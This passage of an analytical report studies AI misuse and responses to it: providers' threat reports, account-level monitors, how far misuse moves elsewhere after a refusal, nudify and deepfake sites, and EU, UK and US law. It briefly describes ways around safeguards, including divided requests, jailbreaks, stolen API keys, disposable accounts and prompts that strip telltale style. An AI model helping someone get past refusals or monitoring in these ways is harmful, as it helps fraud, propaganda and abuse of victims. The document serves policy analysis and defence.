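Other cases involved requests that OpenAI places in a "gray zone", such as translating text, modifying code or building a website. ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's plainly malicious requests but supplied pieces of code that the developer probably assembled elsewhere. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had given the developer abilities beyond what public resources offer. If that is right, the marginal risk was low, although OpenAI was judging its own product and could not see the finished malware in use.

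OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a much larger operation. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. At the end of October, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

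The user's other reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake social media accounts and Chinese open-weight models running on the operation's own computers. One chatbot's refusal was a minor obstacle for an organisation of that size. OpenAI learned what happened after the refusal only because the user returned with a harmless-looking editing job. If the user had given that job to one of the operation's own models, OpenAI would have seen only the refused request.

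Ordinary tools can matter as much as AI models. The same report describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating agency. Social media advertising brought in young Indonesian men, and a chatbot posing as a receptionist sent them to Telegram, where staff pressed them for ever larger payments. The scammers' messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time. OpenAI could not verify this because the conversations and payments took place largely outside its service.

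### What companies can see and choose to publish

These reports show that people combine tools, but not how often. OpenAI had reported on just over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, and that total excludes any networks the company did not detect. An apparent rise in the use of several models could also be due to better detection.

Companies also choose which cases to publish. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic calls its cases the "most notable and novel" and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". In one, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media with a system that compared findings from different AI models. Such cases are useful to investigators at other companies, but they are a poor guide to what most misusers do.

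A company may also have a stake in what it reports on. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, covers only two groups of accounts, both probably Chinese. One posted complaints that data centres raise electricity prices, and the other had links to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. Neither group attracted much attention. OpenAI argues that the campaigns matter because of what they reveal about China's intentions, but the posts also concern OpenAI's own reputation and the data centres it relies on.

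### Watching accounts over time

One remedy is to judge a user's requests together. Brown and colleagues tested this by measuring how often a detector rated a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

A downloadable safety filter scored 60 per cent on single divided requests and 71 per cent on jailbreaks. Extra training on examples of each raised the scores to 76 and 89 per cent. The researchers then built a monitor that kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from each user's history and had a model read them together. With this monitor, the trained filter improved from 76 to 79 per cent, but a larger general-purpose model improved from 71 to 86 per cent. The larger model was apparently better at recognising how the requests fitted together.

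Even at 86 per cent, the monitor rated the harmless user as more suspicious in about one comparison in seven. False alarms rose considerably when harmful requests made up a small part of a user's history, as they would if the user also relied on the chatbot for everyday tasks. The test users were artificial, and the harmless ones asked technical questions on related subjects, which made them more like working scientists than typical customers. The monitor might therefore raise fewer false alarms among the general public.

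As with filters for single requests, most of the people a monitor flags will be innocent if the misuse it is meant to detect is very rare. But a mistaken flag is more serious than a mistaken refusal, because Brown and colleagues' monitor would deny the user all further requests, not just one answer.

Some innocent users have chat histories that look especially suspicious. Before a fatal vehicle explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, the attacker had asked ChatGPT about the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, among other things. People planning a hunt or a holiday ask the same questions. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, so an account full of fraudulent messages may belong to someone trying to avoid being cheated.

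Human review would prevent some wrongful bans, but employees would have to read private conversations. Brown and colleagues' monitor needs only a small part of each user's history, which limits how much a company must keep. But the monitor selects the parts that look worst out of context, and these could easily include questions about illness, drugs or violence at home.

The method also depends on knowing which requests come from the same person. The malware developer OpenAI described worked on the same code across many conversations in a few accounts, a pattern that a monitor could follow. But each account in a Korean-language group seemed to be used for a single task, so investigators had to notice that many were active in the same short periods. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a report by Google Threat Intelligence Group, describes automated systems that register new accounts and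 switch between them.

Brown and colleagues suggest that providers could make disposable accounts harder to obtain by verifying identities or payment details. Customers would lose some anonymity, which some of them, such as dissidents and abuse victims, have good reasons to want. Criminals can also defeat such checks. Anthropic found one group that had used automation to get through identity verification on financial exchanges and online marketplaces.

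Others steal legitimate customers' API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The hacktivist who attacked European parties worked for a month using only stolen keys. To a monitor, that activity would look like the work of the keys' owners.

### Sharing signals between companies

A company cannot see what its users do on a competitor's tools, so companies exchange signals such as email addresses, web domains and traces of malicious software. In one case OpenAI described in October 2025, the email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send fraudulent emails. Public reports can serve as a form of sharing too. OpenAI used Anthropic's published report on an influence operation to link the operation to someone whose accounts OpenAI had banned the year before. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists outside partners and public sources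 among the ways it finds misuse.

Publishing a signal can also make it less useful. After people online began treating long dashes as a mark of AI writing, one scam network asked ChatGPT to leave them out. Sharing signals privately avoids that problem but is harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI typically writes only that it "shared relevant indicators" with partners, without saying how much personal data was shared or how often a signal pointed to the wrong person.

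If one company wrongly suspects someone and shares that signal with others, the person might lose access to several services without knowing where the accusation began. Companies can reduce this risk by sharing evidence tied closely to an attack, such as the address of a fake bank website, instead of conversations or details that many people have in common. They could also treat a partner's signal as a reason to investigate, and ban an account only when their own evidence supports it.

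AI companies cannot catch misuse of privately run models by sharing signals with each other, because none of them has a signal to share. The influence network CopyCop very likely runs models this way.

### Detection where the harm lands

Most harmful projects must eventually reach a victim, and at that point it matters much less which tools produced them. Google Threat Intelligence Group found criminals preparing to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a widely used administration program. The style of the attack code convinced the analysts that an AI model had helped write it, though probably not Google's own Gemini. They warned the program's developer and may have stopped the attack before it began, without needing to know which model the criminals had used or to see their requests to it.

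Social networks have a similar advantage over AI companies in dealing with propaganda, because they can see the accounts that post it, while an AI company usually has to search for them. The Chinese user in OpenAI's February report complained that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, and the posts that OpenAI found had hardly any viewers. In a separate Russian operation, some posts from a batch written with ChatGPT drew tens of thousands of views and others almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the accounts probably mattered more than the text.

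This kind of detection comes late, and sometimes too late. Anthropic describes criminals who breached a software company and went from first access to bulk theft within hours. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. A classmate may send NCII through a private chat, where neither the platform nor the victim can see it until someone reports it.

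Looking for such pictures automatically would mean scanning everyone's private messages. Banks face a milder version of this problem when they check payments for signs of a romance scam. A large transfer to a new partner abroad may be genuine, and blocking it could leave someone without money they urgently need.

People can also abuse the systems meant to protect victims. The Chinese user claimed that operators had provoked a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguing on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025, although OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints were the cause.

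## How much misuse moves elsewhere when one route closes

People who already combine several tools can easily replace one that refuses them. How much harm a guardrail prevents depends largely on whether other misusers do the same. With block rate *b* and displacement *d*, the guardrails on a service that receives *N* attempts at misuse prevent

*N* × *b* × (1 − *d*)

A single value of *d* can mislead, because casual users and determined actors respond differently to a refusal. Suppose a hypothetical service receives a million attempts and blocks 95 per cent of them. Casual users make 900,000 of the attempts and complete 5 per cent of their blocked attempts elsewhere. Determined actors make the other 100,000 and complete 90 per cent of their blocked attempts elsewhere.

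| | Casual users | Determined actors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Blocked | 855,000 | 95,000 | 950,000 |
| Blocked, then completed elsewhere | 42,750 | 85,500 | 128,250 |
| Prevented | 812,250 | 9,500 | 821,750 |

The guardrails prevent about 82 per cent of the attempts. But if each determined attempt does twenty times as much harm as a casual one, they prevent only about 35 per cent of the harm. Displacement is 13.5 per cent when measured by attempts and 64 per cent when measured by harm, so very different figures for the same service can both be correct.

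A guardrail that blocked every attempt would raise the harm prevented only from 35 to 36 per cent. Reducing displacement among determined actors from 90 to 70 per cent would raise it to 48 per cent. That result depends on the invented weight of twenty, but it shows why closing off the alternatives can matter more than improving a filter that already works well.

### The "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument

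Kamachee and colleagues reject the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that safeguards are futile once one capable model without them is public. Taken literally, the argument requires every blocked person to switch to another route (*d* = 1), so it fails if even a few give up. A more moderate version is that so many people switch that safeguards aren't worth their drawbacks, and only measurement can settle whether that is true.

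The piracy research that Kamachee and colleagues cite is relevant because the pirate sites stayed online and only became harder to find. The 11 to 14 per cent rise in legal sales comes from work summarised by Smith (2023). They also cite Danaher and others (2017), who found that people shifted towards legal sources when search engines ranked pirate sites lower.

These results show that inconvenience changes behaviour, but *d* can't be calculated from them because the percentages describe legal sales, not piracy. Suppose a film sells 1,000 legal copies and a 12 per cent rise adds 120, all bought by people who would otherwise have pirated it. That would be almost a quarter of the piracy if there had been 500 pirated copies, but about 2 per cent if there had been 5,000.

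Kamachee and colleagues also argue that early choices last, because other developers build on whatever appears first. Their example is LAION-5B, a collection of images released in March 2022. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in it in December 2023, and a cleaned version followed in August 2024. By then, developers had used the original to train models that people still use. This is a good reason to act before a release, but it also supports the opposing argument, because cleaning the collection did not change the models already trained on it.

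### Civitai's ban on models of real people

In May 2025 Civitai, where Hawkins and colleagues had counted "Celebrity" models, banned models that reproduce real people. It cited pressure from payment companies and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

The company gave uploaders brief notice before removing the models. Users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded models and re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that July. Transformer found that a few accounts appeared to have uploaded much of the material meant for celebrity deepfake pornography. A few committed people can therefore keep the models available to everyone else, and advance notice makes this easier.

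The re-uploaded models amount to about one in seven of the almost 35,000 that Hawkins and colleagues had counted. The ban did not necessarily eliminate the rest, because people had already downloaded the models millions of times and it could not remove the copies on their computers. The archivists may also have saved the most popular models first, and other archives exist.

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, conclude that open distribution lets such models persist, migrate and go on producing harmful content. The re-uploads are evidence of migration, but the number of files does not show how many people use them. Estimating *d* would require download figures from both platforms before and after the ban, and ideally some measure of the images people made. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

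Someone who had already saved a model could still use it after the ban, so displacement for that person is effectively complete. A newcomer who searched Civitai after the ban, found nothing and did not know about the archive may have given up. The ban probably did more to slow the arrival of new users than to stop existing ones, though this is an inference from how the models spread.

### The end of MrDeepFakes

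MrDeepFakes was a website where people shared sexual deepfakes, mostly of celebrities, and bought and sold custom ones. Researchers called it "the most prominent and mainstream marketplace" of its kind, according to CBS News' *AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down*. Much of its early membership came from a deepfake forum with more than 90,000 subscribers that Reddit banned in February 2018. Ding and colleagues recount that many of those subscribers moved to MrDeepFakes.

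The site closed in early May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Its operators wrote that "a critical service provider has terminated service permanently", that they had lost data and that they would not relaunch, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025).

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, measured deepfake activity on three other sites after the closure and the law. They named only 4chan, to avoid sending visitors to the other two. For each site, they estimated how active the deepfake section would have been without them, using a weighted mix of the site's other pornographic sections, chosen because it had closely tracked the deepfake section since November 2024. They then compared the estimate with actual activity over the next 23 weeks.

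To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for the ordinary sections and ranked all the sections by how far each departed from its estimate. A deepfake section that ranked first had departed further than any ordinary one.

| Section | Average weekly posts compared with the estimate | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, board for sexual requests | 3,294 more | 1st of 10 |
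| Site A, deepfakes | 737 more | 1st of 27 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | 103 more | 1st of 51 |
| Site B, "Fakes" | 17 more | 23rd of 43 |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | 65 fewer | 8th of 48 |

Site A also gained an average of 111 more newly active contributors a week than estimated, and Site B's "AI-generated" section gained 11 more. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the closure and the law moved activity around without reducing it overall. Their figures are good evidence that deepfake activity on these three sites did not collapse, but much weaker evidence that the extra posts came from former MrDeepFakes users.

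For one thing, the increase on Site A is probably too large to have come mostly from MrDeepFakes. Earlier researchers had counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepFakes, an average of about 134 a week over its seven years. If all of that activity had moved to Site A, it would explain less than a fifth of the rise there. The comparison is rough, because MrDeepFakes may have been busier than average near the end and a post on one site is not equivalent to a post on another.

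The timing also fits poorly with the closure of MrDeepFakes as the cause, because activity on Site A began to diverge from the estimate in mid-March, about seven weeks before the closure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to a British compliance deadline on 16 March. On 4chan, the comparison follows an 11-day outage that ended three days before the House vote. Ranking first of ten would also happen by chance one time in ten.

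In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on 4chan's request board, 86 per cent asked for a sexual fake, usually of a private individual such as a girlfriend, colleague or classmate. Most people who visited MrDeepFakes for celebrity videos had little reason to start requesting fakes of private individuals.

Better AI tools are another possible explanation. They would increase posting in deepfake sections without affecting ordinary pornography, so the comparison with other sections cannot rule them out. Civitai's ban came in the same month, so some people may have asked 4chan users for images they could no longer easily make themselves.

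Even so, *d* could have been high, because every regular contributor to MrDeepFakes could have moved and still accounted for only a small part of the growth. The study counted people who posted, but much of the site's audience presumably only watched. If many viewers stopped watching when the site vanished, the closure could have reduced the harm to the people pictured even though the posters carried on.

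### What crime research says about displacement

Criminologists have studied whether preventing burglary, robbery or street drug dealing in one setting displaces it to another. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes an offence harder or riskier to commit in a particular setting, typically through measures such as better locks or closed-off streets. They found that displacement was the exception and, when it occurred, was usually smaller than the reduction in crime.

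They also looked for the opposite effect, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Crime sometimes falls just outside the protected area too, perhaps because offenders don't know where the new measures end. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down the results by what offenders changed.

| What offenders might change | Checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion of benefits |
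|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The 26 per cent is the share of checks that found any sign of displacement, not the share of crime that moved, so it should not be read as *d*. Better evidence on *d* comes from 13 studies that allowed the amount of crime displaced to be compared with the amount prevented. On average, less crime moved to other places than the measures had prevented, which puts *d* below 1 but gives no precise value.

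The similar overall counts for displacement and diffusion also come entirely from checks on place. In the other 300 checks, researchers found displacement 84 times and diffusion 52 times. Someone who switches from a chatbot to a nudify site is changing method at least as much as place, so these less encouraging results may be more relevant.

Distance is a further problem. Burglars tend to stay near places they know, and displacement becomes less likely the farther they would have to travel, but internet users can find another site with a search. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) reached a similarly positive conclusion about police work in particular places in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, but that conclusion also depends on physical distance.

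The reviews may also have missed some displacement. Offenders can move to an area that supplies no data or to an offence that victims rarely report. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives internet fraud as an example of a crime that is hard to detect. Reviewers recorded only whether a study contained evidence "consistent with" displacement, and the Center's *Appendix A* recommends using the numbers as a general guide.

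The reasons people stop probably apply more widely than the percentages do. According to the Center, career criminals and people who offend for money are more likely to look for another opportunity, while opportunists often give up. It doubts that teenagers would go to another shop if the one that sold them alcohol closed, because most other shops would refuse them and they might not know which ones wouldn't. A teenager refused by ChatGPT is in a similar position only if nudify tools are hard to find, which they aren't if search results and advertisements lead straight to one.

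### Police action against attack sellers

The trade in denial-of-service attacks is a closer comparison. These attacks flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Sellers known as booters offer them through simple websites, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Like nudify sites, booters sell a ready-made abusive service to people with little skill, many of them young.

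Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, examined how police action affected the number of attacks worldwide. They used five years of records from decoy machines that attackers had tried to use, and adjusted for the season and the rising trend in attacks.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
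| Police take down one leading booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

Closing the forum section where customers found and compared booters had the longest-lasting effect, although it did not shut down any booters. Removing one leading seller had the shortest-lived effect, probably because customers could easily find another.

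The 2018 seizures show displacement directly. Two of the three largest booters disappeared, and the third eventually held about 60 per cent of a recovering market. Some smaller sellers also gained customers, though a sudden influx could stop their services working. Total attacks still fell by about a third for ten weeks, so many customers did not switch immediately.

Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied a larger operation. In December 2022 the FBI seized the addresses of 48 booters, about half of those operating. Twenty-five came back, half of them within 19 hours. Attacks fell by 20 to 40 per cent but recovered within about six weeks. Police seized 11 booters in May 2023, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, and the number of attacks did not clearly change.

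The revived sites received 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the originals, but the number of attacks recovered. Customers had apparently found other sellers, or new customers had replaced them. Measuring only the revived sites would have made the operation look more successful than it was.

These results also show that *d* depends on when researchers measure it, so studies of different lengths could reach opposite conclusions about the same closure. Suppose the booters seized in December 2022 had supplied half of all attacks. A fall of 20 to 40 per cent in total attacks would then mean that between 20 and 60 per cent of their attacks had moved elsewhere at first. When the total returned to normal six weeks later, displacement would have looked complete. Attacks also often fall around Christmas, so the operation may have caused only part of the drop.

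Police redirected the seized domains to a warning page, which let Vu and colleagues follow visitors from one closed booter to another. About a quarter of the 653,107 IP addresses they recorded were used to visit more than one. This is a rough minimum for the share of people who knew of an alternative, because the researchers could not see visits to booters that were still open. It is rough because one person can use several IP addresses and several people can share one.

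When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11 per cent of one seller's PayPal customers switched to paying it in Bitcoin, according to earlier research that Collier and colleagues cite. That suggests many nudify customers might also abandon a purchase if they could pay only in cryptocurrency. But some of the other 89 per cent may have bought attacks from another seller that took easier payments. The original seller probably remained profitable until police arrested its operators.

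Cheap warning advertisements seem to have worked by discouraging people from attempting attacks. For about six months from December 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements that warned people searching for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while those on American targets continued to rise. Growth resumed within a few months of the campaign's end. Collier and colleagues think the warnings undermined many customers' belief that booting was harmless and effectively legal. Similar warnings might deter people searching for nudify tools, if many of them believe the same about fake nudes.

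### How far these results apply to generative AI

Booter customers had sought out an illegal service and paid for it. Someone who sees Grok undress a stranger on X and tries it once has shown much less commitment. Misuse is therefore probably less likely to move elsewhere when a popular service refuses a request than when a booter closes. Closing a nudify site is more like closing a booter, because its customers also sought it out.

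Police can interrupt a booter, at least for a while, because it needs working servers to launch each attack, but nobody can interrupt an image model downloaded to a private computer. Its owner also does not need to find a new seller. For people with the equipment and skill to run such a model, *d* could be close to 1 from the first day.

A fake nude can circulate for years, so preventing one may spare the victim far more harm than preventing a ten-minute attack on a game server. If a teenager loses interest in humiliating a classmate within the first two weeks of a six-week closure, the closure has prevented that picture permanently, even if the total number of fake nudes later recovers.

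### Measuring displacement for AI misuse

The most direct way to measure this movement would be to follow people after a refusal. Web-analytics companies already estimate how visitors move between sites, and a panel of adults who agreed to share their browsing could show how many went to a nudify tool within a day, a week or six months. Researchers would need a comparison group, because some of these people would have visited such a tool anyway. They would also need another way to study minors.

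Companies could test whether a legal warning reduces *d* while still refusing every request to undress someone. A chatbot could show some refused users the standard apology and others a warning that making or sharing such an image may be a crime, then compare how many in each group went on to a nudify site. X, which runs both Grok and the social network, could also check how often accounts that Grok refused later posted a sexual image of the same person made with another tool. That check could have been especially informative after Grok's restrictions in January 2026.

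If a service introduced a new filter in one country several weeks before it did so in another, researchers could also compare visits to nudify sites from the two countries. The comparison would be more reliable if neither country had a major news story about deepfakes or a new law in the same weeks, a condition that the closure of MrDeepFakes did not meet.

Changes in visits to a single tool do not reliably measure changes in total demand, because customers move between tools. Indicator found that one leading nudify site received 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than double its earlier monthly average. Visits to ten of the top sites together had risen by only 4 per cent in six months, which suggests that much of the site's growth came from customers switching from its rivals.

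The most important measure is how many people become victims, whichever tool the offender used. Regular anonymous surveys in schools could estimate this, and helplines and social networks could add counts of new images reported to them. These sources would miss victims who never learn that a picture exists. But if a guardrail reduced misuse on one service while the number of victims stayed the same, displacement would be the first explanation to check.

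## What laws and app store rules have achieved

Most laws against nudify tools are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on the number of victims, which would be the best test of a law or a guardrail. Researchers have mostly checked whether the tools are available instead, by trying to open the sites and searching for the apps.

### What the EU ban covers

The broadest of these laws, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added two outright bans to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may offer an AI system in the EU that makes realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or one that makes child sexual abuse material.

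The ban covers tools intended to make such material, such as ordinary nudify sites. It also covers tools with other purposes, such as chatbots, image generators and photo editors, if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. In those cases, Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, the ban applies only to the part of the system that produces the prohibited content. A company would have to repair or remove an image feature but could keep the rest of its chatbot running.

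The legislators suggest most of the guardrails described earlier, including filtered training data, refusal training and filters on requests and outputs. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Providers must also account for foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards, and correct failures that they notice or that people report.

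This duty is lighter than Minnesota's, under which a single picture that gets through can lead to a fine, but it becomes stricter as the industry improves. ChatGPT and Gemini usually refuse plain requests to undress someone, so a rival that fulfils them would struggle to argue that nothing better was available.

| Case | Does the EU ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A site sells fake nudes made from uploaded photographs | Yes, unless it can reliably show that the person pictured consented |
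| A general image editor undresses people on a plain request | Yes, if its safeguards are inadequate |
| A chatbot puts a real person in a bikini | No, if no intimate parts show |
| A model can make such images only after substantial retraining | Probably not to its developer, but yes to anyone who offers a retrained version for that purpose |
| Someone makes a fake nude at home for personal use | Probably not, though national criminal law may |

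The European Parliament and Council expressly excluded from the EU ban realistic pictures of partly undressed people whose intimate parts are covered. Pictures of women in bikinis and underwear made up much of Grok's output in January, so X's promise to stop Grok's public account from putting real people in revealing clothing went further than the ban does. But the ban would have applied to the full nudity that Grok's app and website produced, unless xAI could show that its safeguards were adequate.

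The AI Act's ban on using AI to make intimate material of others without consent probably does not cover private individuals, such as a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate. Alexandersson (2026) writes in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* that it does, but the ban on use applies to a "deployer", which the Act defines to exclude people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. National law may still make such use a crime, and a separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise publishing such pictures.

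### Open-weight models under the ban

The AI Act exempts some open-source software from its rules, but not from its bans. Alexandersson points out that this still leaves a gap, because the bans cover AI systems and it is unclear whether a file of weights is one. A developer who only publishes the weights may not be offering a system, whereas anyone who puts the model behind an upload button is.

The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had warned that making developers liable for every misuse of an open model would paralyse research and leave the market to a few large companies. According to Köver, the new rules take account of this by making anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, responsible for the result as if it were a new system.

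Much will depend on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Retraining a model for thousands of steps surely counts, but lawyers could argue either way about adding a ready-made LoRA, which takes far less effort. If adding a LoRA does not count, developers of popular image models would have to consider the add-ons that other people are likely to make.

The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. The guidelines may answer some of these questions, but only a court can give a binding interpretation.

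### Who enforces it and what they can do

The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems embedded in very large online platforms. Grok appears to fall into both groups. National authorities supervise nearly everything else, including a nudify site that runs another company's open-weight model.

Those authorities are not equally ready. Germany gave the job to its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, which has more than 40 new posts for its work under the act, as Köver reports. Google and Meta have their European headquarters in Ireland, where the national AI Office was only five months old when the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Austria had not named an authority, according to a press release from its Green party, Grüne (2026).

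People and organisations, including victims, can submit complaints about a tool or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The AI Office has an online complaint form for the systems it supervises. But when a national authority asks it to act on one of those systems, the office can take up to four months to say whether it will.

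The maximum fine under the AI Act is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Google or Meta, 7 per cent would be billions. For small and medium-sized firms, however, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. Lakatos estimates that the average nudify site has a turnover of about $420,000 a year, which would limit its fine to about $29,000. An operator could pay that every year and still earn far more than if it installed a filter that ended the business. The fines therefore give mainstream companies a strong reason to improve their safeguards, but give a typical nudify site very little reason to do so.

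Authorities have other powers that are better suited to small operators. They can order a provider to withdraw a banned system from the market. EU rules on product checks, which also apply to AI systems, let them restrict access to a website when nothing else will remove a serious risk. They can block a site without finding its owner, which is a considerable advantage because most nudify sites hide who owns them. The operator can move to a new address but would lose some of the many customers who go straight to the old one.

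### The first day of the ban

Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. The tenth, whose terms are governed by Estonian law, appeared to be offline, according to NewsIreland.EU. Its operator may have closed it because of the ban, but the cause could also be technical or commercial.

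The investigators then gave ten sites a realistic AI-generated picture of a person. None refused it because of what it showed, eight began undressing the person without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free. At least two sent the picture to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. This is some direct evidence for the inference that nudify sites run on open-weight models, although the labels could be wrong.

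The test is informative about safeguards, although an operator could object that making the nude was legal because the picture showed nobody real. The sites' main precaution seemed to be a box or pop-up in which users confirm that they have consent. This records only the uploader's claim, whereas the EU rules call for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person pictured.

Mantzarlis argues that regulators need either a full view of how the sites process pictures or legal protection for tests with real photographs donated by volunteers. The second option would be quicker against an operator who ignores regulators' letters.

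These results are better evidence of voluntary compliance than of enforcement. The operators had more than four months' notice, yet nearly all the leading sites were still running without convincing safeguards. No authority could have investigated and fined anyone within hours. Green members of the European Parliament, who had campaigned for the ban, commissioned the research. Their interest in the result is a minor concern, because anyone in the two countries could check whether a site opened.

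Supporters had been more confident about the ban. Michael McNamara, one of the members who led the Parliament's work on it, said "Now we are stopping it at source", the Irish technology site TechCentral.ie reported. That is still an expectation, and the first day's evidence shows only that the ban did not stop the largest sites by itself.

That day the Commission also used the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, to send formal questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked whether they had properly assessed the risk of spreading nudify apps and what they were doing to keep users, including minors, from downloading them. The questions do not accuse the companies of breaking the law, but the answers can lead to an investigation. These companies are easy to find and have a lot to lose, so the questions may affect nudify providers sooner than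 the ban.

### British and American law

The EU ban targets tools, while the main US federal law, the Take It Down Act, covers existing images. The Act's ban on publishing NCII took effect in May 2025, and its 48-hour removal requirement took effect in May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, can act against platforms that miss the deadline.

The federal act suits social networks better than nudify sites, because a site that gives its customer a file may have nothing on public display to remove. The act also doesn't require companies to prevent their image generators from making such pictures. Minnesota tried to fill that gap by banning nudification technology, but an appeals court put the ban on hold in October.

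Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no overall fall in deepfake activity on three sites in the months after the act passed. Their study ended well before the removal duty began, so it only provides evidence about the new crime and the closure of MrDeepFakes. To test the removal duty, it would be more useful to compare how long reported pictures stayed online before and after May 2026 than to count removals. That count could rise because platforms work harder or because people post more of these pictures.

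Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. It therefore covers people who make these images privately, whom the EU ban probably misses, and people who post requests on message boards.

The British government used its next law, the Crime and Policing Act 2026, to target tools. The original bill included an offence of making or supplying AI tools designed to produce child sexual abuse material. In January 2026, during the outcry over Grok, ministers said the law would also criminalise nudification tools. British acts of this kind usually take effect in stages, so an offence can be law for some time before anyone can be prosecuted for it.

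| | EU | UK | US (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target of the newest law | AI tools | AI tools and platforms | People who publish NCII, and platforms |
| Fixed deadline for removing NCII | None | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Main enforcers | National authorities and the AI Office | Police and Ofcom | Federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission |

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) make this comparison of deadlines in *Targeted and Ignored*. They see the lack of a deadline in EU law as a weakness and object that victims have to find and report the pictures. Two months before the ban began, they published an audit that searched about 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. It found that 50 members, 46 of them women, were "depicted in or associated with" sexual deepfakes.

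The audit found live manipulated images of only eight members, all women, on the sites. Another category contained 22 members whose biographies or portraits appeared on pages that also linked to AI tools for making such images. In other cases the search found only an old record or a page that may never have held a picture. The audit is therefore better evidence of how easily people can find links to tools for making fake nudes of politicians than of how many fakes exist.

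Shultz and colleagues want the EU ban to cover these "gateway" pages too. A page that only links to a nudify tool generates nothing itself, so its owner can plausibly claim that a ban on AI systems doesn't apply to it.

On 1 April 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could reach 163 of the 181 nudify sites it checked from the United Kingdom. Repeating the check once the new offences are in force would show whether operators have closed the sites or blocked British visitors. The Institute expects enforcement to be difficult because the sites operate across borders and British rules provide little oversight of app stores and payment systems.

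### Lawsuits against operators

American cities and states have also sued under general consumer protection laws already in force. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 popular nudify sites, including companies registered in Britain and Estonia. By mid-2025, Chiu's office reported that ten sites were offline or no longer available in California. One company had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business.

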